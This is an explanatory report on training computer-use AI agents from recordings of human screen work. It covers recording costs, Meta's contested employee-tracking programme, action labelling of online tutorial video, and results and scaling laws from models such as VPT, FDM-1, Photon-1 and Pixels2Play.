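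A large company could afford the wages for recording millions of hours of computer work. *AgentSynth* (2025), a study of computer tasks generated by AI models, estimates what it costs to have people create such tasks by assuming pay of $2 to $25 an hour. At those rates, 40,000 hours of recording would cost between $80,000 and $1 million, and 11 million hours would cost between $22 million and $275 million. By comparison, Meta has committed up to $135 billion to capital spending in 2026.

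The real cost per hour would be higher because someone has to design the tasks and check the results. AgentNet took 634 annotators six months to produce about 22,000 tasks, according to *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026). That is roughly 35 tasks per annotator. Even if each step took ten seconds, rather than the three I guessed, the whole effort produced fewer than 1,200 hours of activity. Models can make trajectories for well under a dollar each, which makes it harder to justify paying people to record short, simple tasks.

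Expert work costs more. At $100 an hour, 11 million hours would cost $1.1 billion. Paying contractors also doesn't by itself produce the months-long projects that p(doom) wants, because a contractor with a list of tasks has no real client, no colleagues and no mistakes from last month to fix. Material from people's past jobs comes closer. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs, after removing anything confidential (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Those files come from real jobs, but they contain only the finished work, not the process that recordings are supposed to capture.

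p(doom) relies on volunteers. It followed its code-editor recorder, crowd-code, with crowd-cast, a tool for contributing recordings of wider computer work. AGI-CAST gives an idea of what willing people can supply: four researchers recorded 646 hours in three months, or about 54 hours a month each. At that pace it would take 17,000 people a year to match 11 million hours. Volunteers could make a big difference to open research, where a few thousand hours of long, labelled work would be a first, but they seem unlikely to supply pretraining on the scale of text.

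An employer has neither problem. It already pays thousands of people to do real work, on computers that it owns.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta tried to collect recordings of its employees' computer work in April 2026 through its Model Capability Initiative. Roytburg reports that a memo to staff said the company's models struggled with basic things such as drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help just by doing their daily work. The software ran on a set list of work programs and websites, which according to RTÉ covered hundreds of sites, including Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack.

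Employees asked whether the software would record their health or financial details, especially since it could monitor their use of Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email on a work computer. When one employee asked about opting out, he answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer reports that Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content.

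Meta confirmed in the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which made things worse. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, and some staff concluded that they were training their replacements. One engineer, in a protest that reached nearly 20,000 colleagues, called the recording an invasion of privacy and objected to a world in which people "are exploited for their training data", according to Futurism.

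More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Bosworth had said that MCI passed a privacy review, but in the petition, which reasonableklout shared on the forum Hacker News as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, employees complained of missing reviews, including the kind that Meta requires before it processes employee data.

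On 2 June, Meta relaxed its recording rules to let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Meta also reduced the software's drain on laptop batteries, after complaints that its heavy data use was increasing people's home internet usage. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who wrote the memo, said the company remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review".

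On 18 June, an employee discovered that other staff could access the collected data. Meta's first fix didn't work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. According to a security notice quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the exposure covered 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations and performance data. Meta suspended the programme and said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

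MCI was still suspended in mid-September, but Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and would make it optional if it came back. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether any model learned from it. So the episode is evidence about collecting recordings, but not about their value for training.

MCI probably collected data quickly. Meta had around 80,000 employees before the layoffs. If half were in the US (a guess) and each spent four hours a day in the listed programs, two months of MCI would have covered more than six million hours of work. That is over half the size of Standard Intelligence's collection, with real logs of keys and clicks instead of inferred ones. But the record would be less detailed, because MCI took only occasional snapshots of the screen.

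### Consent and the law

Meta's MCI software never ran in Europe, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections. Doolpa's *Meta Launches MCI* (2026) reports that Italian law forbids logging keystrokes to monitor productivity, and that German labour courts allow it only when the employer suspects a serious crime. Meta said it wanted the data to train AI, not to monitor employees, but the software would still have logged their keystrokes.

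Employees may not feel free to refuse when their employer asks for permission to record them. RTÉ's analysis also describes this imbalance of power, and argues that workers can push back if they use their rights together. At Meta, most of the pressure came from the petition and internal posts, but it took a security failure to stop the recording.

An employee's consent also covers only that employee. A bookkeeper's screen shows suppliers' bank details, colleagues' salaries and messages from customers, none of whom agreed to appear in a training set. Software can blank out names and account numbers, but it will sometimes also remove the reason for an action. If the bookkeeper changed a payment because of a supplier's message, and the software hid that message, the recording shows the change without the reason for it. The employer may also not want its confidential pricing methods in a model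 that competitors can use.

Optional recording would address some of these objections, but people would switch it off for payroll, legal disputes, layoffs and difficult clients, and the firms with the most valuable expertise would have the most reason not to take part. Routine work would be the easiest to collect, but more recordings of it would help a model least.

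## How are missing actions recovered from screen videos?

Video that people have already put online needs no employer and no recording software, but it rarely comes with a log of keys and clicks. To train on it, researchers first have to work out what the person in the video pressed. The usual method has four steps:

1. Record a small group of people while a program logs their real inputs.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, so that it learns to infer each action from the frames before and after it.
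3. Run this model over a much larger collection of online video and store its guesses as action labels.
4. Train a second model on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

The second model becomes the agent. It will have to act before later frames exist, so in training it receives only the frames up to the current one.

### Why past actions are easier to infer

Standard Intelligence explains why the method suits computer work by noting that if a "K" appears in a document, somebody almost certainly pressed the K key. Predicting the K before it appears is much harder, because a model would need to know what the person was about to write. The bookkeeper clicked B17 because of a suspicion about the total, but once the screen shows B17 selected, a model can infer the click just from knowing how spreadsheets work.

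Baker and colleagues express the whole procedure in one line:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

The right-hand side is the inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action $a_t$ from the whole clip, up to its last frame $o_T$. The left-hand side is behaviour cloning of the agent $\pi_\theta$ on these estimates instead of recorded actions.

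The researchers expected that inferring actions from video would need much less data than learning to imitate people, because the rules of a game are simpler than the range of things people do in it. In their tests, the inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions, was about 100 times as data-efficient as a model trained to imitate people using the same recordings.

An earlier method trained the two models together, using the agent's own attempts as labelled data. Baker and colleagues avoided this because an agent that never manages to use a furnace produces no examples of furnace use, so the labels for those parts of the videos stay poor. Paid players, by contrast, reach most parts of the game on their own.

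### Actions that leave little trace

Copying text usually changes nothing on the screen. A model can only infer the copy when the same text appears somewhere else, perhaps minutes later, which is why Standard Intelligence's labelling model processes minutes of video at a time. The open model from p(doom) processes ten screenshots at five per second, or two seconds of work. It might detect a paste, because a whole paragraph appears at once, but the matching copy usually happened before those two seconds.

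Keyboard shortcuts are difficult for a similar reason. The bookkeeper could have saved the file with Ctrl+S or by clicking an icon, and the result would look the same. This often doesn't matter, since an agent that learns either method will save the file. But p(doom) trained its model on recordings from Macs, where the shortcut is Cmd+S, and warns that the model can confuse Cmd with Ctrl. An agent that learns the wrong key won't save the file.

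Some actions don't appear in the video. If a presenter records only one window and types a file name in another, no frame contains the name. Passwords appear as dots. In these cases, the labelling model can only leave the action out or make something up.

Even an obvious click can be hard to use as training data. Many menus close as soon as somebody clicks on them, so the frame paired with the click may no longer show the menu item. *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns software tutorials into trajectories. For each action, the system searches backwards for the latest frame in which the target is still visible and, as in Wang and colleagues' demonstrations, the pointer doesn't yet reveal it.

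### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues were the first to use this method on a very large collection of video. For the small labelled set, they hired people on the freelancing site Upwork for $20 an hour to play a modified version of Minecraft, which logged their keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. The whole project used about 4,500 hours of play, which cost around $90,000. They trained their best inverse dynamics model on 1,962 of those hours.

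They found the online videos by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", and rejected any with words like "playstation" or "timelapse" in the title or description. This left about 270,000 hours, many of them with channel logos or the player's face over the game. Five workers sorted 8,800 sample images into clean and unclean for $320 in total, and a classifier trained on their answers cut the collection to about 70,000 hours.

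The inverse dynamics model correctly predicted 90.6% of key presses in contractor recordings it had not trained on. Its predictions of mouse movements had an R² of 0.97, meaning they accounted for 97% of the variation. It may have been less accurate on the online videos, since players there choose their own graphics settings, but nobody had input logs for those videos to check this.

The cloned model had half a billion parameters and took nine days to train on 720 graphics chips. Without further training, it could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and build a pillar under itself by jumping and placing blocks. But it played much worse than the contractors. In an hour, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early step towards making tools, while the contractors made 5.44.

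Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on videos of the first few minutes of new games. It got better at what it could already do, making 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but learned no new skills. Fine-tuning it instead on recordings of contractors building a simple house in ten minutes had a much larger effect, and the model began to make wooden tools and then stone ones. A proficient player takes about 2.3 minutes, or 2,790 actions, to make stone tools.

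Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent had ten minutes, which is 12,000 actions, and earned a reward for each item on the way. Its starting point made a huge difference over about 1.3 million games:

- Starting from random weights, it earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. A single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which an agent pressing buttons at random will practically never produce.
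- Starting from the cloned model, it learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the iron.
- Starting from the version fine-tuned on early-game videos, it got all the way to diamond tools.

| Item | Best agent, share of games | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

During reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for moving too far from the cloned model's behaviour, so that it would keep its old skills. Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 games, probably because it forgot how to do later steps while it was still practising the earlier ones.

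The experiment needed few labels but a lot of video. When Baker and colleagues varied the amount of labelled play, the results stopped improving after about 100 hours, which would have cost $2,000. But cloned models began to make crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, and they made stone tools after fine-tuning only when first trained on the full 70,000. Hiring people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same pay.

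OpenAI wrote that the results "bode well for other similar domains, e.g. computer usage". But Minecraft is a fairly easy place to start because it is one program with fixed rules. A desktop labelling model has to handle thousands of programs, each with its own menus and shortcuts. An office agent also has to follow instructions, which the Minecraft model couldn't do. Adding the videos' captions as input made it only weakly steerable.

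### From Minecraft to desktop software

*VideoAgentTrek*, by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, follows the Minecraft method closely. The team started with searches such as "Excel tutorial" and took every video from a channel if at least 80% of a sample of its videos were good enough. They then used a small model to detect the mouse pointer and kept only the stretches where it was visible, which reduced the footage from 10,000 hours to 7,377.

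The team split the labelling between two models, both trained on recordings with logged actions. One finds each action in the video and identifies its type and its start and end times. The other fills in details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. The team extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos this way.

To test the result, the team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on the videos and then on human demonstrations. It completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3% for the same model trained only on the demonstrations. With half the video data, it completed 13.3%.

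In *Watch and Learn*, Song and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model to infer one action from two consecutive screenshots. Instead of human recordings, they used a program that opened web pages and clicked, scrolled and typed by itself, which produced more than 600,000 training examples with known actions. They then applied the model to 53,125 video tutorials for 69 applications and turned each video into one trajectory.

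Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.9% to 13.0% on OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model already specialised in computer use, rose from 27.3% to 31.1%. Song and colleagues also gave stronger models relevant trajectories as examples in the prompt, without training them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.0 points, OpenAI's o3 gained 2.5, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.6. Screenshots alone gave no improvement. Adding the inferred actions helped, and adding model-written reasons for each action helped more. Trajectories from randomly chosen videos didn't help o3.

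A newer approach replaces the specialised labelling model with a general one. Xiong and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro up to four minutes of a tutorial at a time, along with its notes on the earlier parts, and prompted it to list the tasks and actions. The model then located each click using full-resolution frames from the moment of the action and from half a second before and after it. This produced 12.7 million trajectories. When the team checked 200 actions by hand, more than 95% were right.

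| Project | Fine-tuned model | OSWorld without the videos | With the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VideoAgentTrek* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Song and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mimo-VL-7B | 10.4% | 12.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because *VideoAgentTrek* and Xiong and colleagues compare against a model already fine-tuned on other computer-use data, while Song and colleagues compare against the unmodified model. Xiong and colleagues' 1.9-point gain is about seven tasks out of 369, which could be luck, although their model improved more clearly on Android phone tasks, from 23.3% to 31.9%. All of these models are small, and their scores are far below the best agent's 90.2%. The published results show that inferred labels can improve weak agents, but nobody has shown that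 they can produce a strong one.

p(doom) has released its labelling model for anyone to use. It trained the model on recordings from volunteers using its crowd-cast tool, with their real input logs. On 44 short clips of office-type work, the model scores 0.86 on F1, a measure that falls both when a model misses actions and when it invents them. It gets the direction of mouse movements almost perfectly but is much less accurate about the distance, with an R² of 0.66 compared with 0.97 in Minecraft. If these are the five-second clips from p(doom)'s evaluation set, the whole test covers less than four minutes of work.

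### How much do wrong labels matter?

*VideoAgentTrek* reports its errors in unusual detail. Its first model found 70% of the actions in 23 hours of logged video. It did well on scrolling and clicks but found only 8% of individual key presses.

| Type of action | Share of real actions found | Share with the right details |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 73.5% |
| Click | 76% | 71.3% |
| Type text | 64% | 67.1% |
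| Drag | 52% | 36.6% |
| Press a key | 8% | 36.2% |

The right-hand column comes from a separate check of 500 actions in online tutorials. Reviewers counted an action as correct if it would plausibly have caused the change on the screen, and 65.8% passed. If we combine the two tests, only about half of the presenters' actions entered the training data with a correct label. The agent still improved, perhaps because later training on clean human demonstrations corrected some of what it had learned.

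Song and colleagues tested the effect of label quality more directly by labelling the same videos with their own model and with TongUI, an older system, then training agents on each set of labels. On a test set of web actions, their model labelled 91.7% completely correctly and TongUI labelled 72.3%.

| Fine-tuned model and test | No videos | TongUI's labels | Song and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
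| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Windows tasks | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

The poorer labels helped the weaker agent, Qwen, and harmed the stronger one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. TongUI gets its labels from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so in the last two rows that model was trained on its own predictions, including its mistakes. Qwen was trained on predictions from a model that was better at using computers. This suggests that noisy labels are useful only while they are better than what the agent would have done anyway, which would make it hard to improve the best agents this way.

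The 91.7% figure may also be too high for tutorials, because the test examples came from the same automated web browsing as the training data. Desktop programs look different, and the model's six action types do not include a separate one for keyboard shortcuts.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 39-step trajectory, the average length in *VideoAgentTrek*, has about a 14% chance of containing no errors. At 91.7% accuracy per label, the chance is about 3%. Behaviour cloning can still learn from the correct steps in a flawed trajectory, but the history given to the model at those steps includes any earlier wrong actions.

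Errors that follow a pattern are probably worse than random ones. Randomly misplaced clicks may average out over a million examples, but if the labelling model misses most key presses, the agent will learn that people rarely press keys. Standard Intelligence found something like this when it compared training on inferred labels with training on contractors' real logs. Its agent learned mouse control better from the much larger set of inferred labels, but learned typing more slowly. The company blames label noise for the slower typing.

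Better labels alone don't seem to be enough, though. Xiong and colleagues had far more trajectories than *VideoAgentTrek*, and human raters scored the quality of those trajectories higher (4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.05), but training on them improved OSWorld results less. The content of the videos may be part of the reason, although this comparison is weak because the base models differed.

### What tutorials show

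People make tutorials to teach, and researchers then select the ones that explain most clearly. *VideoAgentTrek* looked for videos in English, with captions, little zooming and nothing covering more than a tenth of the screen. Xiong and colleagues also favoured clear instruction. These criteria make labelling easier but exclude many of the videos that look most like ordinary work.

Presenters usually know the answer in advance and can cut out mistakes, so the model gets few examples of someone noticing and fixing an error. Wang and colleagues kept such examples in their demonstrations.

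Cuts can also lead a labelling model to infer actions that nobody took. For example, a presenter might stop recording, fix a broken formula and start again, so that one frame shows an error and the next shows the right total. Song and colleagues remove blurry scene changes, and Xie and colleagues give less weight to changes that affect the full screen, but both methods would probably miss a cut that changes only one cell.

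Presenters also add cues that the agent won't have when it works alone. Many draw a bright box or an arrow around the button they are about to click. A model can learn to look for the box instead of reading the screen, so Xie and colleagues reject videos with too many of these marks. Narration helps because it often gives the purpose of an action, but presenters may talk about a click well before or after they make it. A long pause in a tutorial may mean only that the presenter is talking, whereas the bookkeeper paused to check the work.

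Tutorials seem to improve a model's ability to locate things on the screen more than its ability to choose what to do next. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to extract 45,049 trajectories from tutorials and fine-tuned an open model on part of the data. The model's score for locating a described button or icon in professional software rose from 50.3% to 57.9%. Its score on AgentNetBench, where a model has to choose the next action in a desktop task, rose only from 63.6% to 65.2%. Its score on keyboard shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 16.7%, although the test contained just 30 of them. Xie and colleagues did not test whether the model could complete whole tasks. Xiong and colleagues' results are similar, with gains of 7.6 points on the same test of locating buttons and icons and 1.9 points on OSWorld.

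Unedited recordings, such as livestreams and the long sessions in AGI-CAST, would avoid much of this bias. p(doom)'s model could label them, but they would be harder to label than tutorials because the people recording them aren't trying to make each click easy to follow.

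## What have models trained on recordings learned to do?

Fine-tuning on labelled tutorials raised the scores of small agents, but those agents had already learned about language and images from other data. FDM-1 gives a better idea of what a model can learn from recordings, because Standard Intelligence trained it on screen video without starting from a language model. The company has filmed it shaping a gear in a 3D modelling program, finding a bug in a banking app and steering a car. How well it does ordinary office work is still unknown.

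### How FDM-1 works

Standard Intelligence first trained a labelling model on its 40,000 hours of contractor recordings. The model uses masked diffusion, which fills in blanks over several rounds. Its input is all the frames of a clip, with a blank in place of each action. It estimates how likely each possible action is for each blank, fills in the most likely guesses, and repeats the process with those in place, for 16 rounds in total.

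Suppose a bookkeeper copies a supplier's name from an email and pastes it into a sheet a minute later. In the first rounds, the model might infer the clicks and typed letters, which are easy. It could infer the paste next, because the whole name appears at once. The paste is then good evidence that the bookkeeper pressed the copy shortcut earlier, while the name was selected in the email.

The company also tried training the labelling model with cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss, but typos were "extremely common". A likely reason is that the screen rarely shows exactly when somebody pressed a key. If a "T" could belong to either of two frames, a model that labels each frame separately may put it in both or neither. A model trained with masked diffusion can put the T in one frame and then leave the other empty.

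FDM-1 also needs to take in a lot of video at once, since a bookkeeper may rely on an email from half an hour earlier. The company's encoder fits 1 hour 40 minutes of video, or 180,000 frames, into a million tokens. That is five to six tokens per frame, compared with the company's estimate of about 550 for ordinary image-and-text models. To check that the compressed video was still readable, the company trained a model to transcribe the text on the screen. The model learned about 100 times faster with this encoder than with a standard image encoder.

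Mouse movements need compressing too. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the pointer could make over eight million different movements between two frames. FDM-1 sorts horizontal and vertical movements into 49 size classes each, which reduces the possibilities to 2,401 combinations. The classes are based on the share of the screen's width or height that the pointer crosses. They get exponentially wider as movements get larger, because precision matters less when crossing the screen than in the last few pixels before a small button. Along with each movement, FDM-1 learns to predict where the next click will land, which helps it move towards a target.

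The rest is behaviour cloning, and FDM-1 does not write out any reasoning before it acts. But even this model learned from some language as well as from screens and actions. Its training included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, mainly so that the company could later teach it to follow instructions.

### What Standard Intelligence measured

The company can test FDM-1 on 80,000 virtual machines (simulated computers) and gives each saved version of the model 5,000 attempts at each task. Its six internal tests cover typing, verbal memory, symbolic memory, hitting targets with the mouse, operating interface controls, and computer-aided design (CAD).

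In these tests, the company compared training on inferred labels with training on contractors' real logs. Online video gave better results for mouse control, interface controls and symbolic memory, but the model improved more slowly on typing and verbal tests than it did with the contractors' data. The contractor run stopped early because it had begun to repeat the same recordings. Much more online video is available, though the model seems to learn typing better per hour from real logs.

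In the CAD demonstration, FDM-1 makes a gear in Blender by extruding the faces of a many-sided shape, pulling them outwards to form the teeth. This requires continuous, precise dragging, but the company recorded it on virtual machines that it can copy mid-task, so thousands of attempts can start from the same point. The video shows that the model can make a gear, but we would need a success rate to know whether it can do so reliably.

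In another demonstration, FDM-1 found a bug in a mock banking app by exploring as many states of the app as possible. This is useful for software testing, but it doesn't require understanding what a customer or an accountant wants from the app.

For the drive around a San Francisco block, FDM-1 steered through a web page after its brief fine-tuning. At each moment it chose to steer left, steer right or do nothing, so it did not control the speed. FDM-1 started with 50% accuracy at predicting the driver's choice. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but always predicting "nothing" might do much better, since most driving is fairly straight. A more informative comparison is with a second model that had the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video. It started with much lower accuracy and improved more slowly.

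Standard Intelligence reported no scores for FDM-1 on OSWorld or any other public benchmark, and no results on long office tasks. It says the model has the long-context training needed to become a "coworker" in CAD, finance and engineering, but none of the company's six tests covers finance. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the model.

Standard Intelligence raised $75 million in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the team of six says it expects superhuman performance on general computer tasks and will use the money to train with far more computing power. The update gives no new results.

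### Photon-1, a model pretrained without action labels

In August 2026, another company, Induction Labs, presented a model that needs no action labels in pretraining. The news site gmagazine reports that the company filtered 2 billion public videos down to about 2 million screen recordings. It took one frame per second and removed redundant frames, leaving 18 years of video, or about 160,000 hours.

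Photon-1 learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame in a recording. To predict that a total will appear in cell B41 of a spreadsheet, it has to predict that a bookkeeper will enter a formula there, so it can learn what people tend to do without data on which keys they press. Induction Labs then fine-tuned it on fewer than 35,000 trajectories to teach it how to act, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on virtual machines.

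Photon-1 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Induction Labs' own computer-use benchmark, although Induction Labs estimates that Google used about 27 times as much computing power to pretrain its model. This suggests that screen video can be an efficient source of training data, but the benchmark is unreleased and reinforcement learning may account for much of the result. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's cheaper models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would be a harder comparison. Its computer use led OpenAI's Greg Brockman to speak of an "AGI era" (Fortune, 2026).

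IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs has since trained a model on another source of data, experience the model discovered for itself, and that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work.

### Pixels2Play

Video games are further from office work, but researchers have published much more detail about models trained on them. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* describes Pixels2Play, a model from the company Player2, which released the code, trained models and labelled data. Experienced players recorded over 8,300 hours of play across more than 40 games, from *Doom* to *Euro Truck Simulator 2*, and their key presses and mouse movements were logged 20 times a second.

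The team trained Pixels2Play from scratch and kept it small enough to play in real time on a consumer graphics card. It shrinks each frame to 192 by 192 pixels, turns it into a single token, and works from the last 200 frames, or ten seconds of play. A small second network turns each prediction into up to four keys, a mouse movement and up to two mouse buttons. This setup is enough for a shooting game, but the resolution is too low for the model to read a spreadsheet.

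The team compared four model sizes in two simple games of its own, a hovercraft race and a shooting game, with 16 runs each.

| Parameters | Average lap time in seconds | Hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 41.1 | 25.3 |
| 300 million | 41.7 | 25.1 |
| 600 million | 38.1 | 26.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 36.8 | 26.6 |

The largest model was about 10% faster than the smallest and more consistent. The differences in the shooting game are too small to mean much, because each model's score varied by several points between runs. People who watched videos of the models playing four commercial games also preferred the larger models, without knowing which one was playing.

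Pixels2Play can follow simple written instructions. To create the training data for this, the team used a commercial image-and-text model to label the recordings with instructions the player might have been following. In a maze in the game *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and Pixels2Play often missed one. Adding the instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate for all four sizes of model, though each had only five attempts with the instruction and five without. The model doesn't yet follow instructions that differ much from those in its training data.

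### Causal confusion

A model can predict people's actions well by relying on something that doesn't cause them, a problem researchers call causal confusion. In a well-known example, a model learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, the light predicts braking in the next frame very well. The model may learn to brake in response to the light instead of a pedestrian. Such a model would never start braking when driving on its own, because the light only comes on once somebody has braked.

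An agent that receives its own past actions can make the same mistake by repeating its last action. The bookkeeper might take 60 frames to scroll to the bottom of the sheet. A model that always predicts the previous action would be right 59 times and wrong once, when the bookkeeper stops because the total row has come into view. Its accuracy would be over 98%, but it would scroll past the total.

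The problem gets worse at higher frame rates, because consecutive actions are more alike. FDM-1 works at 30 frames per second and receives its past actions, so it could be vulnerable, but Standard Intelligence has not published a measurement of this. Leaving out past actions avoids this copying, but Player2 kept them because they led the model to hold keys down for several frames, as people do, and made its play look more human.

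The team first studied the problem in a tiny version of the driving example. The model received two useful signals, whether there was an obstacle and whether the brake light was on, along with three random ones. The team measured how much more likely the model was to brake when there was an obstacle but the light was off than when the light was on but there was no obstacle. Networks with more layers learned to brake for the obstacle faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem.

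For the full game model, the team replaced about half of the recent frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the action history unchanged. A model that only copies its past actions would make the same predictions. The predictions changed more in larger models, and in models trained on more data, except when the dataset was very small.

This is good evidence that scale makes a model rely more on the screen, but it can't show whether the model relies on the right part of the screen. In *Doom*, a model that fires when it sees the flash from its own gun would also change its predictions when the frames changed. The measure also kept rising after models had begun to overfit (memorise their training data and get worse at predicting new recordings), so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model.

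### What a power law says about more data

When researchers add training data, a model's error often falls along a power law. For Pixels2Play, the team fitted the formula

$$L(D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$L$ is the error on recordings held back from training, and $D$ is the number of training frames. $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, partly because two people in the same situation may do different things. $D_c$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the error, $L - L_\infty$, shrinks as data is added. Ten times as much data multiplies $L - L_\infty$ by $10^{-\alpha}$.

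For the largest model, $\alpha$ was 0.2336, so ten times as much data removes about 42% of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes about 19 times as much data. The team trained on about 7,000 hours, so the next halving would need more than 130,000 hours in total.

The total error changes much less. The team measured perplexity on key presses, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, and estimated the lowest achievable value at 1.111. By the formula, perplexity falls from 1.146 with 30 million frames to 1.129 with 500 million. Keys are mostly easy to predict because players hold them down for many frames. The small remaining error probably includes mistakes at many of the moments when a player decides to do something else, and those moments matter most for playing well.

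Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, studied how developers should divide extra computing power between a larger model and more data. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. For one design, which split each image into 540 tokens, they estimated that the best use of ten times the computing power would be to train a model about twice as large (a scaling exponent of 0.32) on almost five times the data (an exponent of 0.68). This estimate is fairly uncertain because most of the models were still improving when training ended.

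A second design compressed each image into a single input, and its exponents were almost reversed, at 0.66 for model size and 0.34 for data. FDM-1 is closer to this design because it uses only five or six tokens per frame. If the result carries over to desktops, it somewhat supports Standard Intelligence's claim that computing power is now its main limit.

No one seems to have published comparable exponents for office software, and the largest study of human video comes from robotics. Dyna Robotics trained its model Dyna-2 on first-person video of people using their hands. According to gmagazine, the company used datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours with the same mix of sources, and each larger dataset contained the smaller ones.

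| Error measured | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels2Play: key presses, above the floor | 0.234 | 42% |
| Dyna-2: people's movements | 0.018 | 4% |
| Dyna-2: movements of robots absent from pretraining | 0.071 | 15% |

We can't compare the first row directly with the others, because Dyna's formula has no floor. With its floor included, Pixels2Play's total perplexity falls by only about 1% when the data grows from 50 million to 500 million frames. Dyna's exponents still imply slow progress, since even at the faster rate, halving the error would take about 17,000 times as much data.

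### Does lower error mean more completed tasks?

Pearce and colleagues argue that models with lower prediction error usually perform better, as long as they don't train on the same data repeatedly. They reanalysed an earlier study of models that imitated skilled AI players in Atari games and the dungeon game *NetHack*. In every game, models with lower prediction error scored higher, and the correlation between error and score was stronger than −0.94. But Pearce and colleagues did not test whether their own models with lower error played *Bleeding Edge* better, and they say the link between error and performance on practical tasks is still an open question.

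Robotics studies give some further support. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of human video and found that its prediction error correlated strongly with how well it controlled a real robot. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four increments, while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. The success rate on four real tasks rose with each increment and had not levelled off at 7,831 hours.

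Small reductions in error can also accompany large gains in ability. In Dyna's study, error on human movements fell by only 12% between the smallest dataset and the largest, while average scores on 14 tasks, measured after fine-tuning on up to ten hours of robot data per task, rose from 20% to 53%.

| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
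| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

Dyna Robotics (2026) says performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with more data. That describes the average reasonably well, but not the lockbox task. Ten times more data took the robot from 0% to 90% on that task, a jump that could not have been predicted from its earlier scores. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue expects this to be the result people quote. A company that collects recordings to automate one particular office task could face the same uncertainty.

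Pixels2Play is the clearest counterexample. The team used an inverse dynamics model to label about ten times as much online gameplay video as it had recorded, pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on that video, and then fine-tuned it on the recordings. The resulting model predicted key presses with much less error than one trained only on the recordings. But human judges did not significantly prefer its play, and its results in the two simple games hardly changed. The team suspects that the online video taught it movements that looked odd in a particular game.

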